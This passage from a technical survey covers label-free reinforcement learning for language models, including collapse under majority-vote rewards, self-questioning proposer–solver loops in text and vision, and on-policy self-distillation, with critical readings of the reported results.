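The parameter $u_i$ belongs to problem $i$ alone, while $v$ affects every problem. In a language model, $v$ could be a general preference for a particular number or format. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how strongly it acts. If $F(z)$ is the average push that a vote gives to a problem, the log-odds change at the rate

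$$\dot z_i=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\,\overline{F}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\overline F$ is the average push over all problems. The first term moves each problem towards its own majority answer. It shrinks as $N$ grows, because each problem comes up less often. The second term moves all problems in the same direction, and its strength doesn't depend on $N$.

If half of the problems lean towards each answer, the pushes cancel and $\overline F$ is zero. Random sampling soon creates a small imbalance. With three solutions per vote, $F=p(1-p)(2p-1)$, where $p$ is the probability of the first answer. While $p$ is between 0.21 and 0.79, a small shift towards that answer increases the push in the same direction, so the imbalance grows. Once $p$ has moved outside this range on the problems, the imbalance dies away.

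The result depends on which happens first. In a small set, each problem settles on its own answer before the shared preference has grown much. In a large set, the problems stay undecided for longer, and the shared preference can take over. Ding derives a critical number of problems, with a constant of about 2.6 taken from simulations:

$$N_c\approx\frac{2.6}{\lambda^2\,\ln\big(F_{\max}/F_{\text{start}}\big)}$$

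$F_{\max}$, the largest value of $F$, is about 0.096. If every problem starts with a 62% to 38% split, $F_{\text{start}}$ is about 0.058. With $\lambda=0.1$, the formula gives a threshold of about 510 problems, and in simulations it was 536. Below the threshold, the reward rose and accuracy stayed near its starting level, but above it every problem ended with the same answer and accuracy fell to chance.

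Ding also tested the idea on a small Transformer that judged which of two groups of digits had the larger sum. One version of the network had no direction that could push all answers the same way, and it never collapsed, but putting such a direction back caused collapse. In the ordinary version, collapse became more common with more problems and with a less certain starting model. But predictions made from the initial network were right in only 71% of cases, and one starting model that was safe according to the theory collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

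This is good evidence that a shared direction can cause collapse, but it comes from a toy network. Nobody can yet use it to calculate the threshold for a language model, because $\lambda$ is unknown and a real model has many shared directions. This difficulty appears in the small Transformer, where Ding added a reward for keeping the two answers equally common overall. The reward stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network sorted the problems by some other feature unrelated to the sums.

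The two explanations are compatible. Errors that share almost no direction do little harm in one step, but a slight common tendency among them could grow over hundreds of steps. The faster-than-random accumulation that Wilson and colleagues measured might be the start of this growth, but their runs ended too early to tell.

### Stopping early, easier problems and fixed votes

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with correct answers, to detect when accuracy peaked. This small set was enough because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test. Stopping early keeps the gain but doesn't extend it, and it requires a few answers from outside the model.

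Training on the easiest third of the problems went longer without collapsing. The researchers chose these problems without an answer key, by how strongly the model's answers agreed. Accuracy kept improving over three passes and reached about the level achieved with true answers on the full set. At 16 problems per step, three passes take about 1,100 steps, roughly twice as long as SRT lasted on all of DAPO. The researchers describe the collapse as delayed, and both October explanations suggest why. Easier problems have fewer wrong votes, and a shared push has less effect on a model that is already confident about them.

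They also tried voting once with the original model and keeping those answers as fixed targets, so that the model could no longer raise its reward by giving the same answer to everything. Training was much more stable, and accuracy was about the same as SRT's best. However, Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the original model soon produce much less of the correct update than votes from the current one, even when they are nearly as accurate. Fixed votes thus seem to make training more stable at the expense of some learning, and the targets cannot get better as the model improves.

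### Changing how the vote works

Other remedies still train without labels but use the votes more carefully. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) reinforces the majority answer only when agreement is strong, and otherwise uses the votes to rule out unlikely answers. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates rewards from the whole distribution of answers, on the grounds that a majority vote discards all information about the other answers, one of which may be right.

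RLCCF, a method from He and colleagues, combines several models' answers to each question in a two-stage vote. The size of each model's largest group of matching answers sets the weight of its votes, and the weighted votes are then added across models. Suppose one model answers 12 seven times and 15 three times, while another answers 15 four times, 12 three times and something else three times. Their votes have weights of 7 and 4, so 12 scores $7\times7+4\times3=61$ and 15 scores $7\times3+4\times4=37$. This weighting favours the more consistent model, which helps only if more consistent models are more often right. Each model's training signal also comes partly from outside it, because the other models vote too.

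CoVo, another method in He and colleagues' overview, evaluates the reasoning as well as the final answer. It groups solutions that end in the same answer and measures how consistent their intermediate steps are and how much they fluctuate. A model that writes random text before a fixed answer should score badly. But a model can also follow the same wrong reasoning every time, and CoVo, like voting, relies on consistency being a sign of correctness.

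*Co-rewarding* (2025) attributes collapse to a reward that the current model produces from a single view of the data. It therefore adds a second view, such as a rephrased question, and separates the reward from the current model. Rephrasing may change an answer that depends on the exact wording. But a model that gives the same answer to every question would still be consistent across both versions, so separating the reward from the current model may matter more.

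These methods reduce the number of bad rewards, but none can detect a mistake the model makes consistently. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* noted in November 2026 that the field still had no formal account of when majority votes can be trusted. The standard set by He and colleagues is also hard to meet, since their most stable run looked healthy for hundreds of steps before it failed.

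### Adding a few true answers

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an external tool to check solutions before the vote, so that a popular wrong answer can lose. This signal comes from outside the model, and it works only where a tool can check the reasoning.

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead obtained true answers for a fifth of the problems. They first confirmed that wrong votes drive the collapse. On three Qwen3 models, the accuracy of the votes fell steadily before test accuracy dropped, and leaving out the problems with wrong votes kept training stable.

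Some wrong votes do more damage than others. Wang and colleagues measure the damage by the distance between the advantages that true answers would give, $A$, and those that the vote gives, $\tilde A$:

$$\text{gap}=\|A-\tilde A\|$$

Suppose four of eight solutions agree on a wrong answer. The gap is 2.8 if none of the other four is right and 5.3 if three of them are, because in the second case the vote also trains the model against correct solutions. A true answer therefore helps most when the correct solutions are a large minority. The model improved most when the researchers used this gap to choose which problems to get true answers for. It still collapsed when they chose at random or by the other rules they tried.

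Calculating the gap requires the true answer, so the method, CARE, has to estimate it. One small network predicts whether a vote is right from the model's internal state, the lengths of the solutions and the distribution of answers. CARE keeps the votes that seem reliable. For the rest, a second network estimates the gap, and CARE obtains true answers for the problems with the highest estimates and drops the others. Both networks learn from the true answers as CARE obtains them.

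With this budget, CARE did better than TTRL on mathematics and logic problems and came much closer to the results of training with true answers throughout. But Wang and colleagues measure success by the accuracy of the best checkpoint in a run. A model that peaks and then declines can still score well, so a high score doesn't show how long the improvement would last.

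## Models that write their own questions, in text and from images (2025 to 2026)

The label-free methods described so far still train mostly on questions that people wrote. In a *proposer–solver* loop, one copy of a model writes the questions and another tries to answer them. The solver is rewarded for correct answers, and the proposer is rewarded for questions that are neither too easy nor too hard for the solver. As the solver improves, the proposer has to write harder questions to keep its reward.

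Training on self-written questions still requires a way to decide which answers are right. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) runs code to check them, while *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the majority vote among the solver's own answers.

### Why a half-solved question gives the most signal

If five of ten answers to a question are right, GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If nine are right, each right answer gets +0.33 and the wrong one −3, so the average size of the advantages falls from 1 to 0.6. For a success rate $p$, this average is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is largest at $p=0.5$. Small groups of answers favour questions of medium difficulty even more, because a group that is all right or all wrong gives no training signal. With eight answers, the chance of this is below 1% at a success rate of 50%, but 43% at 90%.

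Huang and colleagues give another argument, based on how far the solver $S$ is from the ideal solution $S^*$ of the reinforcement-learning objective:

$$\mathrm{KL}(S\,\|\,S^*)\ \ge\ \frac{p(1-p)}{2\beta^2}$$

The right-hand side also peaks at one half. However, this is an approximation for large $\beta$, not a true lower bound. For a reward of 0 or 1, the exact distance is

$$\log\big(1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}\big)-\frac{p}{\beta}$$

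This peaks at $p=0.42$ when $\beta=1$ and at $p=0.10$ when $\beta=0.1$. Questions the solver gets right about half the time therefore give the largest single step, but the solver can have more to learn from questions it rarely solves, as long as it sometimes finds the right answer.

### Absolute Zero: code checks the answers

In Absolute Zero, a single model plays both roles. Each task consists of a program, an input and the output that the program produces, with one part hidden:

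- predict the output from the program and the input
- find an input that gives the stated output
- write the program from a description and some examples of inputs and outputs

For the first two kinds, the model proposes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. For the third, the model takes an earlier program and writes new inputs and a description. The system discards programs that crash, use restricted packages or give different outputs on two runs. Python also checks the solver's answers, so a wrong answer gets no reward even if it is common.

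The proposer's reward is one minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always or never succeeds. This favours tasks that the solver can only just solve, since a task solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875 and one solved half the time earns 0.5. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless write that tasks of moderate difficulty earn the most.

Absolute Zero started from Qwen2.5-7B and its programming version, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder. The first model's average score on programming and mathematics tests rose from 39.8% to 46.8%, and the second's rose from 40.2% to 50.4%. The second result was 1.8 points above the best earlier model in the comparison, which had trained on 57,000 curated problems. Most of the gain came in mathematics, where the Coder model's score rose from 23.9% to 39.1% although it had practised only on code. Ordinary training may also bring out some of this ability, since Alibaba's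 own instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scores 46.7%, almost the same as the 46.8% Absolute Zero reached from the same base model.

Larger models gained more, with the 3-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter Coder models improving by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. On tasks like those in training, the two larger models were still improving after 200 steps, while the smallest seemed to level off.

Training the proposer mattered less than the design of the tasks. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 45.4% with an untrained proposer, compared with 43.8% when the prompt left out the earlier tasks meant to steer the proposer towards new ones, and 43.3% with only output-prediction tasks. The loop needed no human-written problems beyond a trivial starting program that returns its input, but people chose the kinds of task and the filters, and Python supplied an outside signal at every step.

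### R-Zero: votes decide the answers

R-Zero applies the loop to mathematics questions in ordinary language, where no program supplies the answer. It trains two separate copies of a model, the Challenger and the Solver. Each round has three stages:

1. The Challenger writes questions and the Solver answers each one ten times. If $\hat p$ is the share of answers that match the most common one, the Challenger's reward is $1-2|\hat p-\tfrac12|$, minus a penalty for resembling other questions in the batch.
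2. The trained Challenger writes 8,000 questions. The program keeps those on which three to seven of the Solver's ten answers agree.
3. The Solver trains for 15 steps on these questions, with the majority answers as targets.

Here $\hat p$ measures how often the solver's answers agree, not whether they are correct. If five of ten answers give the same wrong number, the Challenger still receives the full reward. A badly worded question can also split the answers, just as a hard one can. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) adapts the loop to models that use tools on images, and argues that this reward captures only how uncertain the solver is.

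The table shows average scores on seven mathematics tests and the share of majority answers that were right according to Google's Gemini. All figures are percentages.

| Run | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, score | 49.2 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 54.7 | |
| OctoThinker-3B, score | 26.6 | 27.8 | 28.2 | 29.3 | |
| Qwen3-4B, score | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |
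| Qwen3-4B, right majority answers | | 71.0 | 56.2 | 48.8 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-4B in both roles, score | 42.6 | 47.3 | 47.0 | 45.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3-4B in both roles, right majority answers | | 63.4 | 46.6 | 32.6 | 33.8 |

Qwen3-4B made more than four fifths of its gain in the first round and declined in the fourth. The questions became harder, as intended, but this also made the vote less reliable. Label errors can't explain the whole decline, because a model with 0.6 billion parameters had almost the same label accuracy as Qwen3-4B in every round but peaked after the first round instead of the third. Huang and colleagues suspect that a loss of variety also contributes. Variety does affect performance, since removing the penalty for similar questions lowered the third-round score from 49.1% to 45.8%.

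R-Zero's performance declined after the first round when a single model both wrote and answered the questions. Absolute Zero also uses a single model for both roles, but it keeps improving. Huang and colleagues attribute R-Zero's decline to overconfidence when a model answers its own questions. That overconfidence can't affect the reference answers in Absolute Zero, which come from running Python code.

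In its developers' tests, R-Zero beat Absolute Zero in mathematics on all four models, for example by 49.9% to 46.4% on Qwen3-4B. But R-Zero was trained on mathematics and Absolute Zero on programming, so the result doesn't show that checking answers by vote is better than checking them by running code. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) makes a closer comparison, on integrals. After three rounds, its method, which checks the generated problems with a verifier, scored 11.7 to 20.3 points higher than R-Zero's best round on three tests. R-Zero remained below ordinary GRPO.

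R-Zero may be more useful as preparation for training with true answers. Models trained with R-Zero first scored 2.35 points higher than those trained only with true answers. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) instead uses human data inside the loop, showing the Challenger a few human-written examples and mixing human questions into the Solver's training.

### MM-UPT: votes on existing image questions

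The simplest vision-language version keeps human-written questions and, as in TTRL, bases the reward on a vote among the model's own answers. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) call this method MM-UPT in *Unsupervised Post-Training for Multi-Modal LLM Reasoning via GRPO*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model from Alibaba, for 15 episodes on each of three sets of visual mathematics problems, with the answers hidden.

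The table gives the average of four visual mathematics tests, in percent. The starting score was 49.47.

| Training images | Human questions, true answers | Human questions, votes | Model's own questions, votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry3K | 53.22 | 51.23 | 52.32 |
| GeoQA | 51.65 | 51.97 | 52.67 |
| MMR1 | 53.17 | 53.17 | 52.16 |

For the last column, the model wrote questions from the images alone, without being trained to write them. On the two geometry sets, these questions worked slightly better than the human ones. Images may make self-questioning easier because each image gives the model something different to ask about, whereas R-Zero's Challenger works from the same prompt every time.

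### VisPlay: a questioner and a reasoner

*VisPlay* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies R-Zero's loop to images. A Questioner writes a question about one of 47,000 web images, and a Reasoner answers it several times. As in R-Zero, the Questioner's reward peaks when half of the answers agree, with a penalty for repetition. The Reasoner trains on the majority answer to each question where agreement is between 25% and 75%. *V-Zero* (2026) is a similar method that uses multiple-choice questions and keeps those with 30% to 80% agreement.

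He and colleagues trained three models for three rounds. Many of their published averages don't match the scores on the seven individual tests, so the averages below are calculated from those scores. "Untrained" means the Reasoner learned from questions written by an untrained Questioner.

| Model | Start | Untrained | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30.2 | 39.4 | 45.6 | 46.4 | 48.8 |
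| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.4 | 46.1 | 44.0 | 41.0 | 49.9 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 52.4 | 45.8 | 50.9 | 53.8 | 51.3 |

He and colleagues report that all three models improved, with MiMo going from 43.56 to 45.69, but on the recalculated averages MiMo ended about a point below where it started. The 7B Qwen model lost most of its first-round gain in the second round, and it did worse than with an untrained Questioner until the third round.

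The starting scores also suggest a problem with the testing. On HallusionBench, a yes-or-no test of visual hallucination, the 3B model began at 32.8%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing, and reached 91.8% after one round. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with four options each, the 7B model began at 23.1%, no better than guessing. After three rounds of VisPlay it reached 38.3%, still below the 51.1% that other researchers measured for the original model. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning to answer in a form that the test accepts.

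Label accuracy fell here too, from 72% to 65% and 61% over the three rounds, as estimated by another language model.

### EvoLMM: a graded reward for agreement

Thawakar, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLMM*, argue that an all-or-nothing vote is too unstable for images, because early answers vary so much. Their Solver writes five answers to each question, and each answer's reward depends on the share $p$ of the five that match it:

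$$r=p^{0.7}\times(\text{a penalty factor for long responses})$$

If three answers agree and the other two each differ, the three earn 0.70 and the others 0.32, instead of 1 and 0. The Proposer's reward depends on the entropy $H$ of the five answers:

$$r_{\text{prop}}=\exp\left(-\frac{(H-0.90)^2}{2\times0.35^2}\right)$$

The three-way split has an entropy of 0.95 and earns the Proposer 0.99. Full agreement earns it 0.04, and five different answers earn 0.13.

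They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B for 6,000 steps on about 6,000 images of charts, diagrams and geometric figures. The Proposer's questions became more specific. An early one was "Count the shapes", and the Solver's five answers were "2", "D", "Yes", "C" and "2". A later one asked which labelled corner of a figure could be reached without crossing a diagonal, and four of the five answers agreed.

Accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.7% on ChartQA, a test of reading charts, and from 68.5% to 70.5% on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems. The average gain across all eight tests was 1.3 points, while an all-or-nothing reward lowered the average by 0.4 points. The gain also depended on training only small add-on modules called LoRA adapters, since updating the whole model barely changed the average.

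Thawakar and colleagues also report gains on models from three other families, but these figures are hard to accept as separate confirmation. They report identical gains for InternVL3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.2-11B: 2.00 points on MathVista, 1.08 on MathVision, 1.30 on MathVerse and 0.99 on MMMU. Independent training runs would be very unlikely to match to the hundredth of a point on four tests.

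### Vision-Zero: a game with a known answer

In Vision-Zero (2025), the model plays a version of "Who is the Spy?" against itself. According to Thawakar and colleagues, most players see one picture while the spy sees a slightly altered one. The players give clues about what they see and then vote on who the spy is. Training alternates between this self-play and reinforcement learning with a checkable reward, depending on whether the spy's identity is known.

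The game needs no human labels, but someone has to make the pairs of pictures. One version trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on computer-generated scenes of simple objects, and another used edited photographs. Making the pairs can involve GPT-4o and Gemini, so the training can still depend on other models.

Thawakar and colleagues found that Vision-Zero averaged 65.4% on their eight tests, compared with 65.3% for the original model. In a later comparison on five other tests, it gained about two points.

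### A judge to correct the vote

That comparison comes from Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Judge Themselves*, whose own method, published in March, tries to keep a popular wrong answer from winning. The model writes eight solutions to a human-written question, and each starts with a reward equal to the share of solutions that reach the same answer. A frozen copy of the original model then gives each solution a score $s$ from 0 to 1. Half of the score is for correctness, 30% for reasoning and 20% for use of the image. The reward is multiplied by

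$$g(s)=1+0.2\,\sigma(s-0.95)-0.2\,\sigma(0.40-s)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With these published settings, the multiplier runs only from 0.94 to 1.03. If five solutions share a wrong answer and three are right, even a perfect judge would leave the wrong ones with 0.59 and the right ones with 0.39. It could break a tie but couldn't overturn a majority of even one vote.

Yet the judge had a large effect in the experiments. Averaged over two tests, the original model scored 22.7%, graded agreement alone gave 22.9%, and adding the judge gave 26.9%. The experiments may not have used the published settings.

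Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B for 20 epochs on the same three problem sets as MM-UPT, again without answers. They also measured most of the other methods on the same five tests of visual mathematics and logic, on which the original model averaged 34.6%.

| Method | Material from outside | Main reward for answers | Length of training | Average on five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-UPT | images and questions | majority vote | 15 episodes | 35.4–36.1 |
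| VisPlay | 47,000 images | majority vote | three rounds | not tested |
| EvoLMM | about 6,000 images | graded agreement | 6,000 steps | 35.2 |
| Vision-Zero | pairs of altered images | result of the game | about 29 hours on eight GPUs | 36.6–36.7 |
| Self-judging | images and questions | graded agreement and judge | 20 epochs | 37.0–37.9 |

Self-judging nearly matched reinforcement learning with true answers, which reached 37.5% to 37.7%, and was slightly ahead on Geometry3K. It helped the newer Qwen3-VL-8B less, raising its score from 53.0% to 53.5% on MathVision and from 48.2% to 50.3% on DynaMath. Majority voting lowered both scores, to 51.7% and 46.8%.

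The judge slowed the loss of variety but did not stop it. Pass@10 fell from 57% to 54%, compared with 48% under majority voting. Because the judge never changes, Wu and colleagues expect that its ability will limit further progress, and they leave open when to update it.

### Does agreement show that the model looked?

An image adds information that the model didn't produce, but a reward for agreement among the model's answers doesn't check them against the image. The image affects the reward only if it changes what the model writes. Suppose a photograph shows a green banana, and the model calls it yellow in seven of ten answers because bananas are usually yellow. A majority vote then trains the model to say "yellow" more often. In VisPlay, the question would also pass the filter, and the Questioner would get 60% of the maximum reward for asking it.

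A direct test would be to ask the same questions with the image removed, blanked out or swapped for another. If the answers agree just as often, their agreement doesn't come from the image. Neither Thawakar and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues report such a test, and the main results for MM-UPT and VisPlay don't include one. The same comparison could also be used to drop training questions that the model answers the same way without the image.

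Existing benchmarks suggest indirectly that voting improved the models' mathematics more than their use of images. The text of many visual problems repeats what the diagram shows, so MathVerse was designed to test whether models use the diagram. MM-UPT raised the four-test average by 1.8 to 3.7 points, but the MathVerse score fell in two of three runs, from 43.8% to 42.5% and 43.7%, and rose to 44.9% in the other. Training with true answers raised it to between 45.0% and 46.4%. In the later comparison, MM-UPT did somewhat better on MathVerse, but it lowered ChartQA scores in all three runs. One run also lowered the score on MMVP, a test of general visual reasoning, from 77.2% to 74.6%.

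With the judge, MMVP scores rose in all three runs, to between 77.6% and 79.8%, and ChartQA scores rose in two. These gains fit the idea that scoring the use of the image helps, though Wu and colleagues didn't test that part of the score separately. But the judge is a copy of the model it corrects and can share its errors. Wu and colleagues describe one failure in which most of the solutions reached the same wrong answer and the judge scored it highly, so training reinforced the mistake.

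## A model as its own teacher when given extra information (2026)

On-policy self-distillation also uses a copy of the model as the judge, but gives the copy information the answering model doesn't have, such as a worked solution or an error message. Training then moves the answering model's predictions towards the copy's. Two papers from January 2026 applied this idea to mathematics, science and programming.

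### How the teacher scores an answer

The answering model is the *student*, and the copy with extra information is the *teacher*. The student samples an answer $y$ to a question $x$. The teacher then reads the question, the extra information $c$ and the student's answer, without writing anything itself. At each position $t$, it calculates how likely every possible next token is, given the part of the answer before that position, $y_{<t}$. Training minimises the average distance between the two models' predictions:

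$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}D\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $D$ is a KL divergence or a similar measure. The update treats the teacher's predictions as fixed, so training can't lower the loss by making the teacher ignore its extra information.

Suppose the student is adding 47, 38 and 26 and has written "47 + 38 =". It gives 85 a probability of 60% and 75, a carrying error, 40%. With the solution in view, the same model gives 95% and 5%. The loss at this token is

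$$0.95\log\frac{0.95}{0.60}+0.05\log\frac{0.05}{0.40}\approx0.33$$

Its gradient with respect to each token's raw score is the student's probability minus the teacher's, which is −0.35 for 85 and +0.35 for 75. A training step moves against the gradient, so it raises the score of 85 and lowers that of 75 by the same amount. The gradient is zero once the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

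GRPO, by contrast, gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a mistake in the last line also penalizes a correct first line. A teacher with the solution can still correct individual steps when every attempt fails and GRPO provides no training signal.

### Learning from worked solutions

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, gave the teacher a reference solution to each problem and called the method OPSD. They trained three Qwen3 models on up to 30,000 mathematics problems. These models have a thinking mode in which they write long reasoning, with checks and corrections, before answering. During training, the teacher used this mode and the student did not, but the trained model was allowed to use it in the tests. The teacher was a copy of the starting model and was not updated during training.

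The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and another competition, HMMT 2025. "Fine-tuning" means training directly on the reference solutions.

| Model | Start | Fine-tuning | GRPO, best | OPSD, step 100 | OPSD, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

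Zhao and colleagues write that OPSD matches or exceeds GRPO in every setting. That is clearly true of the smallest model. For the two larger models, it depends on picking the best checkpoint separately for each test, and even then OPSD scores lower than GRPO on HMMT with the 8B model (45.8% against 46.7%). Each test has only 30 problems.

The saving in computation is more convincing. OPSD generated one answer of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO generated eight of up to 16,000 tokens each, a total limit 125 times as high. More than half of GRPO's batches soon had no differences in reward to learn from.

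The teacher and student disagreed most about stylistic words, such as "wait" and "maybe". In the 1.7B model, the average divergence was 0.85 on these words and 0.14 on mathematical ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore capped how much any one vocabulary entry could add to the loss, which prevented a decline on AIME 2024. As printed, however, the capped loss can be lower for a student that differs from the teacher than for one that matches it exactly. For example, with a cap of 0.05 and a teacher that gives two tokens 50% each, a student that gives them 1% and 99% gets a lower loss than one that also gives them 50% each. This might contribute to the collapse that Zhao and colleagues warn can follow after 100 steps.

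### Learning from errors and successful attempts

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced SDPO, which needs no reference solutions. After the student writes a program, the teacher receives the error message or the failed test, along with another of the student's attempts at the same problem if one passed. On tasks where a checker only marks answers right or wrong, a successful attempt is the only extra information.

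On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 contest problems, Qwen3-8B rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. But the model trained on the same 131 problems, using half of the tests later used to grade it. The scores therefore show improvement on problems the model had practised, and they aren't comparable with the 40.5% the paper quotes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

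The science and tool-use experiments used separate test questions. Across five tasks and two models, SDPO averaged about 70% after five hours of training and GRPO about 67%. Much of that lead came from chemistry, where Olmo3-7B-Instruct rose from 22.8% to 80.0% with SDPO and to 56.7% with GRPO. With SDPO, it passed GRPO's five-hour score in 50 minutes. GRPO did better in biology with both models. SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's. The teacher's extra pass over each answer added little time.

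Both the feedback and the token-by-token scoring helped. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the teacher's scores over each answer, so that every token in an answer got the same advantage, SDPO still beat GRPO, but by less. After 60 steps, the student reached 39.9% with error output alone, 42.6% with successful attempts alone and 48.3% with both. The method also needs a model that can use feedback. SDPO barely beat GRPO on the smallest Qwen3 models and did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

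### Where outside information enters

In self-distillation, the model still judges its own answers, as in a majority vote, but it has evidence that can contradict the majority. If most answers to a sum contain the same carrying error, a teacher given the correct working can lower the probability of that error. The limit on what a model can learn from its own outputs alone therefore doesn't apply.

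The extra information given to the teacher varies between methods. In OPSD, it is a solution written by a more powerful language model. In SDPO, it may be the student's own successful attempt, but an outside program identifies the attempt as successful. According to *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026), SDFT shows the teacher an expert's demonstration, and OPCD gives it instructions or lessons from earlier attempts.

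| Method | Seen only by the teacher | Outside signal | Teacher in the main set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPSD | worked solution | stronger model's solution | frozen |
| SDPO | error output or successful attempt | program or answer checker | slowly updated |
| SDFT | demonstration | expert's example | slowly updated |
| OPCD | instructions or lessons | instructions, or results of earlier attempts | frozen |

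Extra information does not always make a model a better teacher. In OPCD, giving the teacher lessons extracted from earlier problems helped, but giving it raw records of those problems lowered mathematics scores. Models trained with SDFT learned new science material better than models trained with ordinary fine-tuning and forgot less, though the smallest model fell behind.

### When knowing the answer harms reasoning

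A teacher model that is given the solution can answer without expressing doubt or checking its work, but a student without the solution may need to do both. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference on 100 difficult problems. Without help, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote an average of 13,054 tokens per answer, including 182.5 words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "check". With the full solution in its prompt, it averaged 1,873 tokens and 8.8 such words.

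They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers of each kind. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on the unaided answers and to 20.2% after training on the aided ones. All the training answers were correct, so the damage came from the reasoning used to reach them.

SDPO had a similar effect on mathematics. With full solutions as the extra information, the same model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40% relative to its starting value, while GRPO raised it slightly. To test the cause, Kim and colleagues ran GRPO with a penalty on ten words that express uncertainty. Answers became shorter and accuracy dropped, though less than under SDPO. Suppressing these words therefore explains at least part of the drop under SDPO.

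Kim and colleagues suggest that SDPO did so well in chemistry because the chemistry set has only six types of question, shared between training and testing. Their mathematics set had 14,000 distinct problems, and the tests contained new ones. When they trained Qwen3-8B on 128 problems or fewer, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with short answers, but these small sets led to the largest drops in scores on unfamiliar problems.

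In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) found that all five thinking models they trained with full solutions became less accurate. Average accuracy on the three competitions fell from 37.2% to 30.8% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 63.5% to 57.8% for Qwen3-8B, but only from 61.2% to 60.4% for OLMo-7B-Think. These losses appeared when the models could write up to about 38,000 tokens. With limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as the originals or better, because they reached an answer sooner.

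A comparison with a larger teacher suggests that cutting off training answers at 4,096 tokens does not explain the loss of long reasoning. Under the same limit, Qwen3-1.7B rose to 39.2% when it learned from Qwen3-8B without solutions, and fell to 35.0% when that teacher was given them. In one answer that ended correctly, the teacher with the solution gave the word "but" a probability about 330,000 times lower than the student did. Training on such scores makes the student less likely to reconsider, even when that leads to the right answer.

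These results don't directly contradict those of Zhao and colleagues, whose student answered without thinking during training. When Kaur and colleagues turned thinking off in training, Qwen3-4B stayed at about 59%, whereas it fell to 53.2% with thinking on. Kim and colleagues tried OPSD's mixed arrangement on Qwen3-1.7B, which improved early and then steadily declined.

### Does the solution do the teaching?

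Adding a solution to the teacher's prompt reveals the answer, but also changes how the teacher writes. In August 2026, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues separated these effects in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* by giving the teacher a worked solution to a different problem and telling it not to treat this as a hint. They kept the student, the loss and the frozen teacher the same.

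Averaged over the three competitions, Qwen3-1.7B went from 36.9% to 40.5% with the right solution and to 41.2% with an unrelated one. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, went from 20.4% to 31.1% and 41.4%. The unrelated solution worked at least as well in every model. Further tests on Qwen3-4B, also with thinking off, varied what the teacher saw:

| Extra information for the teacher | Average accuracy (%) |
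|---|---|
| No training | 18.7 |
| Solution to the same problem | 23.1 |
| Solutions to other mathematics problems | 26.1 |
| One fixed algebra solution | 28.5 |
| The same algebra solution with an error and a wrong answer | 29.6 |
| Solutions to physics problems | 15.9 |
| Final answer to the same problem, without working | 15.3 |
| A worked example of 1 + 1 | 4.3 |
| Nothing | 0.8 |

When the teacher saw only a faulty solution to a different problem, it can't have passed on the answer to the student's problem. Seeing a substantial piece of mathematics probably led it to predict more useful reasoning, which the student then copied. This resembles sharpening more than learning something new. Even after these gains, the 8B model scores well below the roughly 62% that Zhao and colleagues measured for the untrained model with thinking on, so training may partly have restored a way of reasoning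 the model already had.

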